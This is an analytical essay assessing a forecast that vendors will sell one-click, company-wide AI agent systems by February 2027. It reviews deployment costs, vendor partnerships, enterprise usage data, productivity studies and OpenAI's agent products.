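Engineers' pay gives a rough idea of the cost. Fore (2026) reports in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley sends engineers* that forward deployed engineers earn more than $188,000 a year. Adding 30% for benefits and other costs brings this to $244,400, or $4,700 a week. If three engineers spend 12 weeks on an installation, their time costs $169,200. The customer would also have to pay for the software, the vendor's profit and its own employees' time.

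The team size and the 12 weeks are guesses, but the number of complaints matters far more than either. Suppose the agent saves $5 on each complaint it handles:

| Complaints handled in a year | Time to recover $169,200 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34 years |
| 50,000 | 8 months |
| 500,000 | 3.5 weeks |

This explains why OpenAI aims Presence at large companies with repetitive work, and why small businesses would gain most from one-click installation. Wells set out to buy software products that made as little as $250,000 a year in profit. At these prices, a business making that much would spend two-thirds of a year's profit on an agent for one job. Small businesses may have to wait until they can install agents without the engineers that a large bank can afford.

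### Why vendors sell labour with software

OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer*, a job advertisement for its London office, covers work from finding out what the customer needs to designing, building and launching the system. In *Inside OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineer Role*, Ojstersek (2026) interviews Colin Jarvis, who runs this work at OpenAI, and describes a project in Japan to move a customer's old software to newer technology. An engineer might spend one day asking the payments team what must not go wrong, the next turning the answers into tests, and a third writing the new code. Engineers spend about half their time at the customer's site, though in Japan the share is around 80%.

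Jarvis's group began with two people in 2025 and had about 140 by August 2026. A separate business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, had about 200 more. If all 340 worked in teams of three and each team installed one agent every 12 weeks, they would install about 490 agents a year. More than a million businesses use OpenAI's products, so giving each one an agent would take about 2,000 years.

OpenAI has therefore recruited four consultancies to help install its Frontier platform, in partnerships announced in February 2026 (*Introducing Frontier Alliances*). McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) help executives choose where to start and reorganise the work. Accenture and Capgemini also connect Frontier to the customer's systems and data. OpenAI argued that the limiting factor "isn't model intelligence" but how companies build and run agents.

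The consultancies agree, but they have an interest in doing so because they sell this kind of help. Fortune's *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini* (2026) quotes Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, as saying that transforming a business "requires more than great models". OpenAI's view is more persuasive because a software company usually earns more from a product that customers can install themselves. But its argument also shifts responsibility for disappointing results from the model to the customer. The benchmark failures described earlier show that the models of early 2026 were partly responsible.

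In May, OpenAI (2026) set up the Deployment Company, in which it owns a majority stake, with more than $4 billion and 19 partners, including investment firms and consultancies. OpenAI also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm that has about 150 engineers and deployment specialists and counts Tesco and Virgin Atlantic among its clients. A typical project starts with a study of where AI would be most valuable. The customer's leaders then choose a few pieces of work, and the engineers start by building systems for those rather than for the whole company.

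In April, Google Cloud (2026) announced a $750 million fund for its partners and said it would place its own forward deployed engineers alongside consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte. It says more than 330,000 people at partner firms are trained to install its AI, so Google's capacity depends far more on its partners than on its own engineers. The Decoder's *Google is hiring hundreds of engineers to help customers adopt its AI* reports that Anthropic announced a joint venture with private equity firms in the same month as OpenAI's. AWS has committed $1 billion to an organisation that will place thousands of engineers with customers, according to TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*.

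Vendors also send engineers to learn how their models need to improve. In the Japanese project, a model kept making simple mistakes, and the engineers could tell OpenAI's researchers which kind of code conversion it needed more training on. A customer working alone might only have complained that the software was unreliable. Jarvis wants to keep his group fairly small for this purpose and let the Deployment Company grow to meet demand.

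Companies appear to want something like Wells's harness. Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, met hundreds of customers in her first 90 days. Four months before Wells posted his prediction, she wrote in *The next phase of enterprise AI* (Dresser, 2026) that companies are tired of separate AI products "that don't talk to each other" and want "a unified operating layer for their business". That is close to Wells's "company AI harness". She was selling Frontier at the time, but the $4 billion suggests that OpenAI and its investors believed her.

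### Whether agents could do the installing

All this work may be permanent, because each company has its own old software, its own definition of revenue and its own unwritten exceptions to the refund policy, and somebody has to learn them. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the online storage company Box, expects hundreds and perhaps thousands of technology companies to hire forward deployed engineers. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, he recommends the job to new graduates. OpenAI's *AI Adoption* news page lists an article from 22 October called "What forward deployed engineering means at OpenAI".

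On the other hand, Jarvis told Ojstersek that his engineers should ideally make themselves obsolete, and that if a customer needs them again for the same problem, they probably didn't solve it fully. OpenAI started the Deployment Company partly because the same problems kept coming up at different customers. Such problems are good candidates for automation, and some of the work is already automated. The team in Japan uses AI for the migration, and Codex proposes changes to Presence agents after launch. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that engineers at Virgin Atlantic use Codex to restructure old code in 30 minutes instead of two weeks.

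The rise in hiring could mean that every installation will always need engineers, or that vendors need them for a few years to find out which parts to automate.

Suppose a 12-week installation consists of six weeks of building connections and tests, three weeks of interviewing staff and agreeing policies, and three weeks of security and legal review. If agents did the building ten times faster, it would take three working days instead of six weeks, and the whole installation would take 6.6 weeks. Even if they did the building instantly, the interviews, policies and reviews would still take six weeks.

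A vendor would have to shorten the other six weeks in different ways. An agent could interview 50 employees at once, which might save most of the interviewing time. A standard contract and security report that many customers' lawyers accept could shorten the review. Ready-made agents would also help. Deloitte already has more than 1,000 for Google's platform, though it advertises that it can tailor each one to the client.

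Agents will probably take over most of the technical work, perhaps soon given how fast they are improving at programming. How long it takes to agree on policies will depend more on the company. The owner of a golf app can decide on a refund limit, a definition of revenue and an acceptable level of risk in one afternoon. At a bank, the same decisions might involve four departments and a regulator. So one-click installation is much more plausible for the small businesses that cannot afford engineers.

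### The heaviest users

Businesses that buy AI don't all use it heavily, as OpenAI's customers show. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, published in August 2026, ranks the company's enterprise customers each month by output tokens per active user, the amount of text the models generate for each person who uses them. OpenAI calls the top 10% "frontier firms", whether or not they use its Frontier platform, and those between the 45th and 55th percentiles "typical firms".

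Frontier firms, the top tenth in OpenAI's ranking, generated 2.6 times as many output tokens per user as typical firms in January and 8.3 times as many in June. There will always be a gap between the top and the middle of such a ranking, but it did not have to triple. The gap was widest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and narrowest in manufacturing, at 5.3 times. Because OpenAI redoes the ranking each month, the frontier firms in June may not be the same ones as in January.

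Frontier firms also use plugins more. A plugin combines instructions for a kind of work with connections to the company's data and tools. A sales plugin, for example, might contain the sales team's playbook and a link to the customer database. In a given week, 21% of active users at frontier firms used a plugin, compared with 9% at typical firms and 95% at OpenAI.

OpenAI believes that context and tools of this kind help set the leading firms apart. The figures are consistent with that, but they could also reflect enthusiastic employees who both install more plugins and generate more text. Even at frontier firms, about four in five active users went a week without using a plugin. A company AI harness would connect everyone's agents to the company's systems from the start, which would be a big change for nearly all of OpenAI's customers.

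Codex, which does other computer work as well as coding, has gained users fastest outside engineering. Since February, weekly users at enterprise customers have multiplied by 108 in legal departments, by 41 in both sales and recruiting, and by 26 in marketing, but by five in engineering. Much of the difference is probably because the other departments started with fewer users. If a company had one lawyer and 1,000 engineers on Codex in February, the same growth would give it 108 lawyers and 5,000 engineers. Still, agents have spread well beyond programmers, as a company-wide harness would require.

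Tokens are a weak measure of what a company gets from AI. OpenAI admits that a short answer can be highly valuable and a long one nearly worthless. Suppose one company's agent settles a refund with 2,000 tokens, while another's searches the wrong records, starts again and uses 16,000 tokens to settle an identical one. The second company would score eight times higher on OpenAI's measure. Agents also generate more text than chatbots because they work through many steps, and Codex accounted for 64% of enterprise customers' output tokens in June. A company that replaced its chatbots with agents would rise in the ranking even if it got no more work done. OpenAI also sells tokens, so it has an interest in treating heavy use as a sign of success.

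### Whether heavy users earn more

Alongside these figures, OpenAI published a working paper by Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026). *How Organizations Use AI* matches ChatGPT Enterprise accounts with the financial records of US public companies. The companies that adopted the product had median revenue of about $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for the rest.

The researchers then asked whether revenue per employee was related to how much a company used ChatGPT. After accounting for industry, number of employees, total assets and physical assets, they found that revenue per employee was "not meaningfully associated" with output tokens per employee or messages per active user. Messages per employee and the share of employees who were active had a positive link with revenue, but it was too uncertain to rely on.

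This result doesn't show whether AI raises revenue, because the analysis compares companies' ChatGPT use with their revenue from the previous financial year. Suppose a company earned $400,000 per employee in 2024, then used ChatGPT heavily in 2025 and earned $440,000 per employee that year. The analysis would compare its 2025 use with the $400,000, so it would miss any gain from AI. The researchers tested whether companies that already earned more went on to use ChatGPT more, but not what happened to revenue afterwards. *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question* (Forlini, 2026) criticised this omission, and Fortune later updated the article to make clear that the revenue figures predated the ChatGPT use.

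In another of the paper's comparisons, based on 2025 financial results, companies that generated the most tokens per employee tended to have higher revenue and market value per employee, even compared with companies of similar size in the same industry. That is more encouraging for OpenAI, but it doesn't show whether the heavy token use or the strong financial results came first, since a company with high revenue per employee can more easily afford to experiment.

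The paper discloses that three of the five researchers work for OpenAI and the other two were paid contractors. They still published a result of little use to OpenAI's sales staff, which counts in their favour. A much better test would introduce agents in a randomly chosen half of a company's branches and compare the two halves' profits a year later.

The paper also reports that six months after a company adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, its executives sent fewer messages than other active users, while its early-career employees sent the most. Wells expects a chief executive to make the click, but that person may know less about the product than the company's early-career employees.

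### How many businesses use AI

OpenAI's customers have all chosen to buy AI, so they are a poor guide to businesses in general. The U.S. Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of businesses every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, between 17% and 20% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was 37%.

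Use had since grown to 24.6% of all businesses by late September and early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) charted the bureau's data up to 22 October and found an average of 40.7% for the largest firms over the latest six surveys. These figures cannot be compared with those from before November 2025, when the bureau stopped asking only about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function. A company that used AI only to write emails might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

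TechInformed reports that nearly 60% of the US firms that use AI do so in only one to three business functions. For most companies, then, a company-wide harness would be a large change from using a few separate tools, or none.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had made no difference to employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The survey came out in February 2026, so most of the period it covers was before companies had capable agents. It is good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 changed little, but much weaker evidence about the agents on sale now.

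### From more code to more products

Software is the best place to look for larger effects, because programmers adopted agents first and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who began using AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from software that completes lines of code as developers type to agents that work on a task alone.

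| Measure of output | Level with AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits, the researchers' measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap because only the commit figure includes agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, a September article for MIT Sloan, that the researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases because the agents cannot release software. Without them, commits still rose by 140%.

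Demirer and his co-authors attribute the difference to the people who review, test and release the code, whose work has not sped up to match. They estimate how well extra output from one stage can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next, and get an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which is low. If the two inputs count equally, the output of a stage is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work arriving from the stage before and H is the human effort at this stage. Both start at 1, so Y is also 1. If AI doubles A and nobody works harder, Y rises to only 1.21. If A becomes unlimited, Y approaches 1.26. The reviewers could have an infinite supply of code and still get only 26% more through.

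A company that installed agents in every department could have the same problem in many of them, because most companies have someone who must approve work before it goes ahead. Its marketing agent, for example, might draft 20 campaigns a week for a manager who has time to read three. The study's exact figures may not apply elsewhere, since it covers public code and not the private software that companies write for themselves.

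Wells has a good answer, which is to replace the people who review, test and release the code with agents. Human effort would then no longer limit any of the stages. This would give a company run entirely by agents an advantage over one that adds agents to its existing staff, provided the agents' reviews are good enough to trust.

One-click AI would not remove the last bottleneck, which is the customers. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in most of four large online marketplaces from mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Rocketable would avoid part of this problem by buying products that people already use. But even if its agents released 100 new features for a golf app in a day, golfers would have no more time to try them.

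## Whether the forecast is coming true

By 6 December 2026, 104 of the 184 days in Wells's forecast had passed. Since July, OpenAI had launched an agent for office work, an always-on assistant, and an agent that answers a business's customers. Whether any of these fulfills the forecast depends on how it is interpreted, because a one-click product for a whole company could be anything from a sales page to a company that runs itself.

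### Four readings of the forecast

The table sets out four readings, from the weakest to the strongest, with the evidence that would settle each by 24 February 2027.

| Reading | What would have to be true | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One purchase | A vendor advertises a single product for several business functions | A dated product page that offers agents for support, finance and marketing, for example, under one contract |
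| Self-installation | A company can set the product up without the vendor's engineers | An ordinary customer gets shared agents working in several departments without outside help |
| Dependable work | The agents then do reliable work across those departments | Error rates from months of live work, checked by someone other than the vendor |
| Superintelligence | The agents outperform the best people in nearly every intellectual field | Blind comparisons with leading specialists in many fields |

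A fair test of self-installation should allow more than one click, because staff have to sign in to their apps whatever the vendor does. The test could be whether an ordinary customer can finish installing the system in an afternoon without speaking to a salesperson. A journalist with a company account could check this in a day.

It takes much longer to show that agents do dependable work. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that its agents make serious mistakes in fewer than 1% of jobs. It would need to check a random sample of at least 300 jobs and find no serious mistakes, because even with a true rate of 1%, a sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To test five departments this way, people would have to check at least 1,500 jobs.

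Some mistakes come to light only when a customer complains or leaves. A 90-day trial that ends on 24 February had to start by 26 November, so a product launched in December or later can't produce 90 days of evidence before the deadline, even if it works perfectly.

Superintelligence in the usual sense is very unlikely to arrive in 80 days. Claude Fable 5.2 matches a professional on only 41% of freelance projects, and most professionals are not the best in their field. Wells uses the term more loosely, for agents that beat people within one function, which is a much easier standard to meet. Showing that an agent meets it would still require a blind comparison, for example between the agent's support calls and those of the best support staff. OpenAI has reported only that its phone agent meets the standards the company uses for frontline staff.

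### What companies could already buy in August

If Wells's prediction requires only that vendors pitch one product for several jobs, it had already come true when he made it. In July, OpenAI's *Introducing the ChatGPT for small business program* (2026) pitched one product to owners who have to be "marketer, accountant, salesperson, operator, and strategist" at once.

ChatGPT Work, also from July, is a mode of ChatGPT that acts across a user's connected apps and files. *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Work, an agentic tool for automating business workflows* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that it breaks a large goal into smaller tasks, works on them for long periods and asks for approval before sensitive actions. For example, if a manager wanted a quarterly sales review, it could collect the figures, build the spreadsheet and slides, and ask before emailing them. The manager can set this up without an engineer,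 but the agent works only for the manager, not for the whole sales department.

In April, OpenAI released workspace agents, which a team can share. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes them as a way for teams to turn their best practices and repeatable workflows into agents. One example agent watches Slack, support channels and public forums for comments on a product and turns them into prioritised tickets.

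A company could therefore have put agents into several departments in August without help from OpenAI's engineers, which arguably passes the self-installation test too. But its staff would have had to describe every workflow. Eight departments with five workflows each would need 40 agents, which would take 20 working days if each took half a day to build and test. The new part of Wells's forecast would come true if a vendor cut those 20 days to an afternoon and gave the 40 agents common goals.

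### An assistant for every employee

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September. In *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, Riley (2026) describes agents that each have their own cloud computer, can reach more than 4,000 apps and learn their owner's preferences from feedback. An owner can give a dot a goal and leave it to work, or open its computer at any time to see what it is doing.

A dot also looks for work when nobody has given it any. It reads its owner's apps during this time but cannot send messages or change anything in them. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, his dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. Actions that could affect an account or share information must first pass an automatic review, and a separate monitoring system can stop a dot that seems unsafe.

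In one respect, OpenAI has gone further than Wells predicted. On 18 November, it made dots available by default to eligible organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large companies. Their chief executives did not have to click anything, and administrators had to act only if they wanted to block dots.

However, switching dots on does not create any, because each employee has to set one up individually, according to Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026). A company of 300 people could have up to 300 assistants, each working for a different person. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared delegating to a dot with delegating to an engineer or "a chief of staff", who also usually works for one person.

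Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, gives a good example of what 300 such assistants could miss. A software supplier emails the office manager of a 40-person agency to say that its annual plan will renew on 1 November instead of 1 December, at a new rate. The operations lead had planned to cancel some users' licences before the renewal, and the finance lead has the cost in December's budget. The office manager's dot may well notice the email, but it will alert only the office manager. The operations and finance leads have their own dots, but those read different inboxes.

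If the plan costs $600 per user per year and the operations lead meant to cancel it for ten users, the agency would waste $6,000 because nobody passed on one email. This gap is real, and it is the kind of coordination problem that a company AI harness would have to solve. Reynar has an interest in pointing it out, because his company sells a rival product that turns incoming messages into shared tasks.

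OpenAI launched Space alongside dots, and it partly addresses this problem. *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* (Scribner, 2026) describes Space as a workspace where teams, ChatGPT and dots can share information and work on projects together. Space would help the agency if the office manager or her dot put the new renewal date there and the other dots checked for it.

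The cost of dots is also unclear. Enterprise customers pay nothing for them until 14 January, when OpenAI will start to charge a flat rate that depends on the type of work. Digital Matters found no published rates as of 19 November. Work that a dot passes to ChatGPT Work or Codex costs extra. A chief executive deciding whether to keep dots for the whole company would have to ask OpenAI for a price.

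OpenAI now presents dots mainly as a product for individuals. Its September launch page, *Introducing dots*, called them "always-on agents built to handle everything". On 2 December, OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. The announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, called them "proactive personal assistants". Its first examples are an unexpected rise in an internet bill and a television that has dropped in price since the owner bought it.

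### What early testers found

Early testers like dots but have had trouble with them. Shipper (2026) reports in *Vibe Check* that a dot became the main way of using ChatGPT within days. It sorted incoming emails and Slack messages, and flagged a conflict between a new flight and a meeting request Shipper had not yet read. But it often dropped messages, had problems with permissions and failed to connect to the browser. Shipper thought it too buggy to recommend at launch and advised most people to wait a week or two.

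In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees also reports using a dot more and more in the days after the launch. According to Newsroom America, Casey Newton's dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule and answered his bookkeeper's questions. After limited testing, Newton called the dot highly capable and intuitive.

In *ChatGPT Dots*, a more recent report from a small business, Hoeijmakers (2026) describes reading OpenAI's introductory email several times without seeing what was new, since existing AI tools already had access to the firm's documents, calendar and correspondence. After a few days with a dot, Hoeijmakers began to see a difference, which was that users give a dot a continuing responsibility instead of asking it one question at a time, as they do with a chatbot.

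These reports are good evidence that dots save time for people who run small firms or write. They cover only a few days of use, and each is mostly about one person's dot. They can't show whether dots in support, finance and engineering would work well together, or how often a dot makes a mistake that its owner doesn't notice.

### Agents that work for the company

OpenAI is also testing specialist dots, which work for an employer instead of an individual. Each has its own identity and credentials, and one defined job. OpenAI has tried them internally on procurement, invoice processing and customer support. A specialist dot for procurement could have handled the supplier's email in Reynar's example if the email had reached it.

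Specialist dots are the closest OpenAI has come to the agents Wells describes, but customers can't simply switch them on. Customers start with small pilots, in which OpenAI's engineers help define each agent's responsibilities. Presence also comes with help from engineers.

Business Agents, which OpenAI launched in beta on 10 November, are much easier to set up. A business claims its profile in ChatGPT and supplies its product and policy information. According to OpenAI's *Businesses in ChatGPT*, the agent then answers customers' questions under guidelines the business controls. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT* that the service is free at launch. The agents are available only to eligible online shops and service businesses in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*.

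For a small shop, this may be the closest yet to one-click AI that works for the business itself, but it covers only one function. A customer could ask the shop's agent how long refunds take, but the shop would still need a person or another agent to reconcile the payments and fix the checkout.

In October, a company called Kylon offered what it calls a "company harness", almost exactly Wells's name for the product. That suggests other people in the industry find the idea useful. But a vendor could use the name for either a full set of coordinated agents or a chatbot with a few connectors, so the name alone doesn't show whether the forecast is coming true. A customer's account of how long the installation took would be much better evidence.

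Microsoft could have an advantage in installation because many companies already keep their email, documents and staff accounts in its software. Microsoft describes Work IQ as a layer that provides information to both its Copilot assistant and the agents that customers build. Work IQ follows a company's existing permissions, confidentiality labels and audit rules. Microsoft is also working with OpenAI to let companies manage specialist dots through Agent 365, Microsoft's system for controlling agents.

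A company would still have to build its custom agents and connect any systems that Microsoft doesn't run. Google also offers ready-made connections. But Google's spending on partners and engineers and Anthropic's joint venture with private equity firms suggest that the largest vendors don't expect most big customers to finish this work alone in the next few months.

| Product | Launched | Whom it serves | Who sets it up |
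|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace agents | April 2026 | A team | Employees, one workflow at a time |
| ChatGPT Work | July 2026 | A person | The user |
| Presence | July 2026 | A company, one job at a time | OpenAI's engineers or a partner firm |
| Dots | September 2026 | A person | Each user |
| Specialist dots | September 2026, as a pilot | A company, one job at a time | The company with OpenAI's engineers |
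| Business Agents | November 2026 | A company, for customers' questions only | The business |

A company can install some of OpenAI's products by itself, but these serve a person, a team or one function. The agents that could take over a company's internal jobs come with engineers to set them up. For Wells's forecast to come true in more than a trivial sense, a vendor would have to offer agents like the specialist dots that are as easy to set up as a Business Agent.

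OpenAI could do this quickly. Dots took 64 days to go from their first paying users to worldwide availability on the Plus plan. If specialist dots took as long, OpenAI would have to start rolling them out by 22 December to meet the deadline. A vendor could offer ten ready-made agents for common jobs, with standard permissions, and let a chief executive accept them all at once.

But dots spread quickly partly because a person can connect an inbox without asking colleagues to agree. Ten specialist agents would need a company's policies, and the vendor would take a much larger risk. An assistant that misreads a calendar makes one person miss a meeting, while an invoice agent that misreads the approval policy could pay the wrong suppliers for weeks. By 24 February, an easy installer for small businesses seems quite possible, but one that suits a bank seems very unlikely.

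### Other views of the timing

Amjad Masad, the chief executive of Replit, has described a company that increasingly runs itself. That is close to Wells's long-term aim, but Masad describes a gradual change, in which a chief executive never faces a single decision about whether to install such a system. Replit sells tools for building software by instructing an AI, so it would gain customers if more companies thought this way.

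Ioannis Antonoglou of Reflection AI expects companies to need "maybe a decade or two decades" to rethink how they work. His company sells Asimov to businesses, and a long transformation would give it years of customers who need help. But a start-up founder usually has more reason to tell investors that a market is imminent than that it may not arrive until the 2040s, so his caution deserves some weight.

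Antonoglou's estimate is 20 to 40 times as long as Wells's six months, but both could be right. A vendor might sell a one-click product in February 2027, and the average company might still need until 2040 to write down its exceptions, settle its definitions and decide which of its managers' jobs still make sense. A company could also install the product in a minute and then leave most of it switched off.

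Wells and Antonoglou would disagree if Wells meant that the harness will do dependable work soon after the click. Antonoglou argues that much of a company's knowledge exists only in calls and conversations, which implies that the harness will not, at least in companies with many employees. The best test would be to install the same product in a firm of five people and a firm of 500, then compare the agents' error rates after three months. If the larger firm's agents did just as well, unwritten knowledge would matter much less than Antonoglou thinks.

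### How similar forecasts have fared

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but were still too cautious.

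Todd was more optimistic than most, but he still underestimated AI progress. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. So when a forecast about AI sounds too bold, that is weak evidence against it.

Company leaders were the exception, as Todd found that they had been slightly too optimistic. Wells is a company leader, with a product to build and investors to please. His deadline is so close that a small error could easily make him miss it. If he underestimated the time needed by a quarter, a one-click product would go on sale around 11 April, and he would have missed his date despite being nearly right about the industry.

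Todd's results are mostly about how capable models would become and how much money their makers would earn. Wells's forecast also depends on how easily companies can deploy agents, so two earlier predictions about work are a closer comparison.

In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, Altman, who was about to sell AI agents, wrote that the first ones might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Agents started doing real work in 2025, above all in programming. But the best agent on the Remote Labor Index matched a professional on only 2.5% of projects that October, and in *Firm Data on AI*, nine in ten executives reported that AI had so far made no difference to employment or productivity. Altman's forecast, which he hedged with "may", was right that agents would arrive but wrong, for most companies, that they would change output by the end of the year.

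Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more precise prediction in March 2025. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within 12. By that autumn he said this was true of many teams at Anthropic. It was not true of software in general, so his prediction was too early for the industry he seemed to be describing.

Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code now looks much closer to the truth, though his date was perhaps a year too early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated that developers with AI tools produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as they would have without them. If those developers still wrote as many lines by hand as before, AI wrote 16.3 of every 17.3 lines, or 94%. But their software releases rose by only 30%, so anyone who took Amodei's prediction to mean a similar jump in finished software would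 have been much more mistaken.

Wells's forecast is easier to fulfil than Altman's or Amodei's. It needs only one vendor to offer one-click, company-wide AI, while Altman's required changes inside thousands of companies and Amodei's required most programmers to work in a new way.
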